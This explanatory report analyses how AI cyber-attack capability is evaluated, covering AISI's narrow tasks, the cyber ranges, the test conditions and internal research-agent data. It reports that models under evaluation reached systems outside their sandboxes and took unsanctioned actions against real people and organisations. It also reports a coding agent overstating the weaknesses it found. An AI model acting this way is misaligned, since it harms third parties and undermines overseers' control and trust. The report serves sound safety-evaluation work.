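Each narrow task tests a particular skill on a self-contained target. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes a full suite of 96 tasks, 70 of which AISI uses for comparisons with older models. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of the 70. Another 25 call for one to three years of security experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten.

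AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains how AISI turns the results into a time horizon. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks, the longest of which takes about 12 hours, and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It gave every model a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task, then calculated each model's 80% horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

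AISI's budget experiments show that a cap of 2.5 million tokens is too low to reveal what recent models can do. AISI keeps the cap because it makes results comparable over time. The cap also makes strong models fail more often, and AISI needs failures to estimate a time horizon.

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell sharply within three months. The table compares its two estimates with a third that AISI calculated from METR's software results, all at 80% reliability.

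| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Cyber, February 2026, models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR's software tasks, models since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check covers only the choice of models, and every model took the same tasks, most of which have estimated times. METR's similar result supports the estimate better because it comes from different tasks.

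Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then did much better than either cyber trend implied. If Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon, from September 2025, had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached eight hours in about August 2027. Mythos Preview was already passing every run of the suite's eight-hour-plus tasks in spring 2026. This rough comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

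### When a model passes the longest tasks

Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

Results like these set a lower limit on a horizon but hardly any upper limit. Suppose, for simplicity, that all six tasks take 12 hours, that each counts as one independent pass or fail, and that success follows METR's logistic curve with a steepness *b* of 0.6. The chance of passing all six then depends on the model's true 80% horizon:

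| True 80% horizon | Chance of success on each task | Chance of passing all six |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 80% | 26% |
| 100 hours | 96% | 79% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.5% | 97% |

Longer assumed horizons always fit six passes better, so the data can't rule out even extremely long ones. A few failures on longer tasks would rule them out, but the suite doesn't include such tasks. This is why the upper error bars for both models are so large. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons at all. In July, AISI gave a rough figure of 14 hours for the best models at 50 million tokens. That is longer than any task in the suite in May, so the figure relies on extrapolating the curve beyond those tasks.

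Six tasks are also a small sample, and AISI has only a few human times for them. The tasks may happen to be easy for AI, and AISI's results on its expert-level tasks suggest they might be. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time with up to 50 million tokens. Mythos Preview never fails the longest tasks but fails about a quarter of its expert-level runs, so it must be failing on shorter ones. AISI may have used different versions of the model for the two results, but it also notes more generally that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly.

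### Two simulated networks

In a cyber range, the agent starts with access to the network, as many real attackers do. AISI's experts build vulnerabilities into the network and arrange them in a sequence that leads to a final objective. Nobody defends the network, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. The agent starts without login details and has to reach a protected database. To get there, it has to learn what is on the network, gain access and move from one section to the next. AISI divides this route into 32 steps, which TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes as checkpoints along a largely sequential path. Cooling Tower has only seven steps. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical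 equipment, but the route also passes through ordinary office systems.

AISI's first results appeared in March 2026, in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%. The number of steps rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget and showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker could get this improvement without technical skill by paying for more tokens.

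Even so, no model finished all 32 steps, and the best single run reached 22. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

The first complete attack came a month later, when Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. The table gives results with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

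| Model | Average steps | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5's initial result was 2 successes in 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and AISI reported 3 in 10 in May. With so few attempts, one extra success changes the rate by ten percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts runs from about 7% to 65%, so these results can't show whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than the first Mythos checkpoint.

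The improvement between the two Mythos checkpoints is also uncertain. If both had the same true success rate and nine of their twenty combined attempts succeeded, the newer one would have at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result makes chance a less likely explanation, because no model had completed that range before.

If the improvement is real, a model's name does not fully identify what an evaluator tested. Developers often keep training a model after giving evaluators a pre-release version, so a test can understate the capability of the version customers receive. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners also got the newer checkpoint. A reader who knew only the April result would have thought that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower.

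### Why one step is not worth another

The best run completed 22 of 32 steps, more than two thirds of the total, but those steps accounted for less than half of the time a human would need. The March study estimated that an expert would take 14 hours to complete the whole range and about six to complete the first 22 steps. That averages about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten. In human terms, an agent that goes from step 25 to step 30 therefore does about three times as much work as one that goes from step 5 to step 10.

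These times are estimates. By April, AISI had raised its estimate for The Last Ones by six hours, to 20, and the effect on each step's time depends on which steps the extra hours belong to. Steps also differ between ranges. Recent models completed a third to a half of The Last Ones but only about a fifth of Cooling Tower, which has less than a quarter as many steps.

The order of the steps also affects the score, because an agent that can't get past step 12 gets no credit for later steps, even if it could do all of them. For example, the first Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the office part of the Cooling Tower network, so AISI did not conclude that the checkpoint was bad at attacking industrial systems.

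The average number of steps may also not match any actual run. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint averaged 22 steps, but three of its ten attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. In July, NIST and AISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, on the same range. It averaged 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6, but completed the range once, which Opus 4.6 never did.

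The two measures diverge in a simple model where every step has the same chance of success and the run ends at the first failure.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 95% to 98% completes about 50% more steps on average, but it finishes the attack almost three times as often. The real steps are not equally hard. In this model, which assumes they are, an agent that finished 30% of the time would average about 18 steps, four fewer than Mythos Preview did. Mythos Preview's failed runs got further than equal difficulty would imply, which fits the human times and suggests that the later steps are harder, though ten attempts are only weak evidence.

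### What a chain tests

Mythos Preview passed every run of the six longest narrow tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. On The Last Ones range, even the better checkpoint failed four in ten attempts with 40 times that budget. The range takes a person about 20 hours, compared with 12 for the longest narrow task. By AISI's power law relating tokens to human time, it should need only about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as that task. But no model in AISI's later budget study solved the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder, which is at least 12 times the cap on the narrow tasks. Tasks vary a lot around the power law and the human times are rough, but length alone probably doesn't explain a gap this big.

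In a narrow challenge, the agent has the considerable advantage of knowing which system to attack and that there is something to find. On a range, it has to decide which of about 20 computers to focus on, recognise when something it found much earlier has become useful, and abandon routes that lead nowhere. Because the 32 steps of The Last Ones depend on each other, they form one long task in METR's sense rather than 32 separate challenges.

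AISI found some direct evidence that the two tests measure different things when it compared open-weight models with older closed ones. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The difference was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. Still, a model can apparently match a stronger one on separate skills but be worse at combining them.

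Strong models can also score close together on isolated challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one group of isolated challenges, and 100% and 85% on another. On Zero Energy, a harder range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

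Explaining why a model fails on a range is harder. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI points out that the model may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to keep planning and working for that long. An evaluator could try to separate these explanations by starting new runs where the agent stalled and giving it everything it should have found by then. If the fresh agent passes the step easily, the length of the original run was the problem, but if it fails again, it probably lacks the skill.

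### Steps, completions and tokens

The number of completed steps is most useful while models are still far from finishing. At 10 million tokens, every model in AISI's tests had a completion rate of zero, so completion rates alone would have shown none of the progress from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6. The milestone an agent reached is usually more informative than the step count, and AISI marks the important milestones on its charts. Knowing that an agent gained control of a new section of the network is more useful to a defender than knowing it reached step 17.

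The completion rate matters more for judging danger, because an attacker who wants the database gets little from the first 31 steps. A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. On a real network, however, the failed attempts might alert defenders, and the ranges in these tests do not simulate detection.

Both measures are hard to interpret without the token budget. Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when its budget rose from 10 to 100 million tokens, and at 100 million the first Mythos checkpoint completed about six more than Opus 4.6. An evaluator who gave 100 million tokens to Opus 4.6 but only 10 million to the Mythos checkpoint might have seen no improvement. AISI therefore plots average steps against tokens used and shows the range from worst to best run as a band around each line. The lines for three of the older models are less reliable above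 10 million tokens. AISI had 15 runs up to that point but only five up to 100 million, so a change in slope at 10 million may only reflect the smaller sample.

Token counts are a poor measure of cost when models' prices differ. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would be useful if failures happened at random places, since one of the 71 might succeed, but they would add very little if every run stopped at the same step. An average line on a chart doesn't show which of these is happening.

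AISI has not calculated a time horizon from its ranges because it had only two. A single 20-hour task can show that a model succeeds 60% of the time, but not how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The ranges may also be becoming too easy to measure further progress, as the narrow suite did. NIST reported that by July 2026 the strongest US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that isolated challenges may be close to saturation and that ranges without defenders may soon follow.

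## Conditions a cyber evaluation must control

AISI's experts built a weak route into each of its earlier ranges for the agent to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI published the first results from Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. The implications for a real network depend on where the agents started, what protected the network and whether anybody was watching it. Conditions like these affect the score in any cyber evaluation.

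### The Zero Energy network

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to design, build and secure it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the corporate, management and research parts of the range's simulated company each have their own system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated computer for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and endpoint protection monitors individual computers for malicious activity.

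The agent started on a Linux computer connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers by recovering the hash, or scrambled form, of an administrator's password. AISI told the agent this objective but not how to achieve it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
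| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the median time and cost. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Building a network is a different task from breaking into one, so a useful comparison would need the time skilled human attackers take.

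The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI says a model can meet this threshold either by devising and carrying out a new attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal, or by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many real critical systems. Zero Energy tests something close to the first ability, but it cannot test the second because it is a single simulated network.

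### A head start, no safeguards and no security team

An error in the range's router settings let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The agents had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The runs therefore show that the models could get from a foothold to control of the research systems, but not that they could have broken in from outside.

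AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. Suppose an agent always succeeds from a foothold but can gain one from outside in only 30% of runs. It would complete the whole attack in 30% of runs, and comparing the two tests would show that the outer defences caused all the failures.

AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. The 12 successes in 12 runs therefore show what the model can do without those safeguards. A member of the public using the released version might get much less from it.

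No security team monitored the network or responded to alerts, so the test can't show whether the agents would have avoided detection, kept their access or caused damage on a live network.

Unlike a real company's network, the range was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so it offered fewer weak points but also less to search through. AISI turned off some Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they worked badly on the simulated computers. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The missing protections and updates may have made the attack easier.

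AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. That is a fair description of what the models can do on this range, but not of their success rate against real companies, which an alert security team could reduce to well below 100%.

### Starting access and credentials

An agent that starts with a working login skips the steps needed to get one, which raises its score. Starting too far from the skill under test can lower the score for reasons unrelated to that skill, as happened when the first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in Cooling Tower's office systems.

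AISI clearly stated the agents' starting access when it tested its own defences. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, agents attacked a separate copy of AISI's research platform. They began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information researchers should not be able to read. The exercise therefore shows what an agent could do with an insider's account or a stolen one.

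An agent's actual access may differ from what the evaluation design specifies, as it did in Zero Energy. Before the first run, an evaluator can check from the agent's computer which systems the agent can reach and which accounts it can use. After the runs, reviewers can search the transcripts for connections that the design should have prevented.

### Planted and unplanted routes

A planted attack route guarantees that a cyber range has a solution and lets the evaluator count steps along the way. It also tends to raise scores, because the designers supply weaknesses that work together, which a real network might not have. NIST lists the planted route among the reasons The Last Ones differs from real networks.

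A failure is harder to interpret without a planted route, because there may be no solution. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are informative only because the two Astra models proved that a solution exists.

Evaluators can also test agents on a real system, where nobody has planted the weaknesses. On AISI's research platform, agents found a previously unknown weakness that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Exploiting it took five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens.

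A network with no planted route can still be accidentally easy to attack. An evaluator can check for this by having human experts attack the network first, then comparing the routes the agents take across runs. Twelve successful runs that all used one overlooked flaw would be weaker evidence about other networks than twelve that used several different flaws.

### Defenders and detection

Leaving defenders out of an evaluation raises scores because the agent can act conspicuously without being stopped. Irregular tests evasion separately from attack skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of Irregular's evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%, although GPT-6 Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model can apparently get much better at attacking networks without getting better at staying hidden.

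Defenders would also make an agent's speed matter. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would escape notice 45% of the time, compared with 11% for one lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median. The two models have the same completion rate on Zero Energy, but on this defended network GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed four times as often. Real detection also depends on what the agent does, and an agent that expected to be watched might work more slowly.

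The quality of the monitoring also matters. When agents attacked AISI's research platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Adding detection could therefore make a test much harder or hardly any harder, depending on the product.

An evaluator can start by recording alerts without acting on them, which shows when a security team would have had a chance to respond. To find out whether the team would have stopped the attack, the evaluator needs runs in which the team can intervene.

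Evaluators should also list the defences they used, because "hardened" has no standard meaning. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the same model solved Zero Energy, also a hardened network, in every completed run. These results can both be right if the defences differed.

### Safeguards and refusals

If a model refuses a task, the scorer normally records a failure, even if the model could have done it. Safeguards can therefore make a more capable model score lower than a weaker one. OpenAI reports that, in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. With safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol might get further on some tasks because it refuses less often.

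These percentages can't be converted into success rates on a cyber range, because an attack involves many requests, some of which look harmless on their own, and a person whose request fails can try different wording. Measuring the effect of safeguards reliably requires running the same tasks with them on and off and counting refusals separately from unsuccessful attempts.

The score with safeguards off is relevant if someone might steal the model or find a way round its protections. The score with safeguards on is more relevant to ordinary public use, but safeguards can vary between users. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk and offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer refusals. Evaluators should report which version they tested.

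### Tools, scaffolds and human hints

A better scaffold can change a ranking of models. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap. Anyone who saw only the first ranking would have underestimated what an attacker could do with the lower-ranked models.

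Human hints can raise a score even more easily. Telling an agent which of 20 computers to examine may save it hours of searching. AISI's exercise on its own platform included autonomous runs and runs in which a security researcher approved every action and followed up promising leads. Both methods found the main weakness, so human guidance wasn't essential to finding it. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

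Restricting tools can lower a score. The Zero Energy agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up documentation or download code as a real attacker could. Evaluators should publish the instructions and tool list, record every human message during a run, and try at least one other scaffold before concluding that a model can't do the task.

### Budgets, runs and checkpoints

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 50 million, the limit in AISI's earlier budget experiments, would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded.

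Even when all 12 of 12 independent runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to about 74%. If all 12 fail, it extends up to about 26%.

The evaluator must also decide which runs count. A fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so it is reasonable to exclude it. Counting it as a failure would only lower the success rate to 92%. The choice could matter more in other tests. If faults mostly interrupt long runs, and long runs are more likely to fail, excluding interrupted runs makes the agent look better than it is.

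AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November. Checkpoints of the same model can differ, as Mythos Preview's did, so a report should name the exact checkpoint tested. A few repeat runs on the released version would show whether its performance had changed.

### Prior exposure to solutions

A model may have read the solution to a challenge during training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

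Prior exposure could explain the 61-point gap, since people publish detailed explanations of known vulnerabilities, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by testing a model whose training ended before any of the vulnerabilities became public. That model can't have read solutions to either set, so if it also does worse on the newer set, the newer set is probably harder.

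Prior exposure tends to make known challenges look easier than new ones, but it can occasionally lower a score if the agent persists with a remembered method that no longer works.

Zero Energy was well protected against exposure when AISI first used it, because the network was new and the agents had no internet access. It may be less protected in future because AISI has published a technical report on the range and plans to test other companies' models on it. Some of those models could have the report in their training data. Changing details of the network between tests would help but would make results harder to compare.

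### Checking that a success is real

A scorer can check success on Zero Energy because an agent is extremely unlikely to guess the password hash it must find. But a correct hash doesn't show how the agent got it. If a fault in the evaluation software exposed the hash, an agent could pass without attacking the network. Reviewers therefore need to trace each success through the transcript, and AISI has released a tool called Transect to help with this.

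An agent's own account of the weaknesses it found is less reliable than a demonstration of them. When AISI asked a coding agent to review the source code of its research platform, the agent produced more "high" and "critical" warnings than the other methods did. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. The agent's review was the easiest method to set up, but sorting its warnings took so long that it needed the most human time overall. Counting only weaknesses that someone has demonstrated on the running system gives a lower but more credible total.

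Strict verification can also make a score too low. If a range accepts only one password hash as proof, an agent that reaches the company's secret research by another route gets no credit. The evaluator should check failed runs for such cases before treating the failures as evidence of inability.

### Keeping the test isolated

Evaluators normally run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the agents' access to outside systems. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that an agent able to run its own code could otherwise put critical systems at risk. Poor isolation can also inflate the score, because an agent with unplanned internet access might find the answer online.

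Paubox reports that in July 2026 OpenAI said models undergoing a cyber evaluation had gained unauthorised access to systems outside their test. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to imitate the conditions an attacker might have. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Investigators do not think these actions caused any real-world harm. Out-Law adds that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

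Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that some of the company's test environments had internet access by mistake. A technical check of the sandbox could have caught that error, but it would not have prevented AISI's incident, where internet access was planned. Evaluators therefore also need to set limits on what an agent may do and monitor whether it stays within them.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's controls for outside testing now include technical checks that sandboxes are isolated and systems that can stop a run before an unauthorised action, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

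The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials, and emergency shutdown procedures that the evaluator has already tested. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. That warning is especially important in capability tests, where the evaluator may have switched those safeguards off.

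### Realism and comparability

Many of these choices make a test either more realistic or easier to compare with others. The Last Ones has unrealistically weak defenses, but evaluators have used it on models from several developers. Zero Energy is closer to a well-defended company, but its published results cover three models from one developer. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so nobody can put the two sets of results on one scale.

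Human defenders would add realism but also variation. A skilled team might stop an agent that a tired one would miss, and a team that had already seen ten attacks would be better prepared for the next one. Automated defenders would be easier to keep the same for every model but would represent real security teams less well.

An evaluator can't test every combination of conditions. Nine conditions with two settings each give 512 combinations, and running each one twelve times at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would take over $1 million in model use alone. Changing one condition at a time from a fixed baseline needs only ten sets of runs, for about $20,000. This would miss some interactions, such as defenders mattering more when an agent is slow, but it would show which conditions have a large effect on their own.

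The best compromise is probably to keep one range unchanged for comparing models and to use newer, more realistic ranges to judge current danger. Readers can use both kinds of result if the evaluator reports the conditions in enough detail.

| Condition | What a published cyber result should state |
|---|---|
| Starting access | Network position, accounts and permissions, and any access the agent had by mistake |
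| Target | Defences and update level, whether the route was planted, and which routes agents used |
| Detection | What monitoring ran, who could respond, and which alerts occurred |
| Safeguards | On or off, which version, and the number of refusals |
| Help | Instructions, tools, scaffold, internet access and human hints |
| Budget and runs | Token and time limits, all attempts including excluded ones, and median as well as best results |
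| Model | Exact checkpoint, test dates and any differences from the released version |
| Prior exposure | Age of the tasks, what is public about them, and when the model's training data ends |
| Completion | What counted as success and how reviewers confirmed it |
| Isolation | Limits on outside access, how the evaluator tested them, and any breaches |

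## Evidence from real work

Agents also do a lot of work that nobody designed as a test, such as fixing a researcher's broken training script. These jobs come with the vague instructions and stray files that benchmark designers remove, so evidence from them avoids the main weakness of benchmarks. But the evidence lacks most of a benchmark's controls, because nobody has timed a person on the same job, written a scorer for it or checked that it is typical.

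### How OpenAI measures delegated research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, gives the most detailed figures so far. OpenAI estimates how often agents finished a delegated task without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for two task lengths.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
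|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how OpenAI measured its earlier success rates. The tasks came from the research organisation's ordinary use of coding agents. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine.

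Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier can't tell how 40 of 100 tasks ended, and 46% of the other 60 succeeded. Only about 28 tasks are known successes, so the true rate for all 100 could be anything from about 28% to 68%.

The durations are also estimates. If their errors are as large as those METR found in the SWE-bench Verified estimates, some tasks are in the wrong row of the table.

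Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The 46% average would therefore be a poor guide for a team that mostly writes serving code.

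### What researchers choose to delegate

Differences this large mean that the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose monitoring makes up 20% of delegated tasks in March and serving code makes up the other 80%. At OpenAI's two rates, agents would succeed 36% of the time. If monitoring grew to 60% of tasks by October, the same agents would succeed 57% of the time. This rise of almost 22 points is about as large as the real one in the two-to-four-hour band.

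The actual mix of tasks did change, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. But OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the agents improved more than the table shows.

OpenAI could remove some of this bias by calculating the success rate for each type of work and then weighting those rates by March's mix of work. That would not correct for researchers who have learned which serving-code jobs agents get wrong and now do those by hand. A better test would be to run the March model on the October tasks, provided OpenAI had saved the code as it stood when each task began.

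OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't rely on a classifier. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen. That is a good sign that agents were solving problems people used to bring to colleagues.

The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of tokens a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, including time spent on failed attempts. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

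### Naam's factor of 33

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that data from inside companies contradicts forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He compares the company data with the forecasts at an 80% success rate. The forecasts he uses include time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

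| Benchmark or forecast | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI estimate for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The internal horizons follow from the last row. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives 9 minutes for Google.

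Naam cites Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon as the source of its internal data. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It adds that some components are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

Naam thinks the gap exists because benchmarks need tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut problems over messy real work. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

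The success rates OpenAI published allow a rough check of both claims. Two points are enough to fix METR's logistic curve. If every task in a band has the length at the band's geometric midpoint, about 2.8 or 5.7 hours, the curves give these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and the 80% horizon did grow slowly. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's new suite, though the trend has hardly collapsed.

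The 50% figures are also more reliable. All four success rates are below 50%, so the curve has to extend far beyond the data to reach 80%. If the true October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes; if it were 37%, the horizon would be about 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in either case. Small errors in the success rates could therefore produce an apparent slowdown at 80%.

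### How much of the gap is real

Naam discusses three criticisms in an addendum: that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. A problem with the human times may be more serious than any of these.

The objection to ECI is that Naam compares real work with extrapolated horizons, not measured ones. If his factor of 33 uses the same 12 minutes as above, it implies a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours. METR's November update reportedly put the best models' horizon at about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues usually found, the 80% horizon is between 7 and 10 hours. The 6.6 hours is therefore plausible, but the 26.7 hours looks much too long, and the factor of 133 that depends on it looks much too large.

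The comparison may also use times for people who know the code to different degrees. METR's times come mainly from contractors new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small experiment. OpenAI doesn't specify whose time it estimated in September. If it meant a researcher who knows the project, a 12-minute job at OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors between 1 and 3.6 hours. That would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. These numbers are rough, but correcting for familiarity with the code could account for most of the gap.

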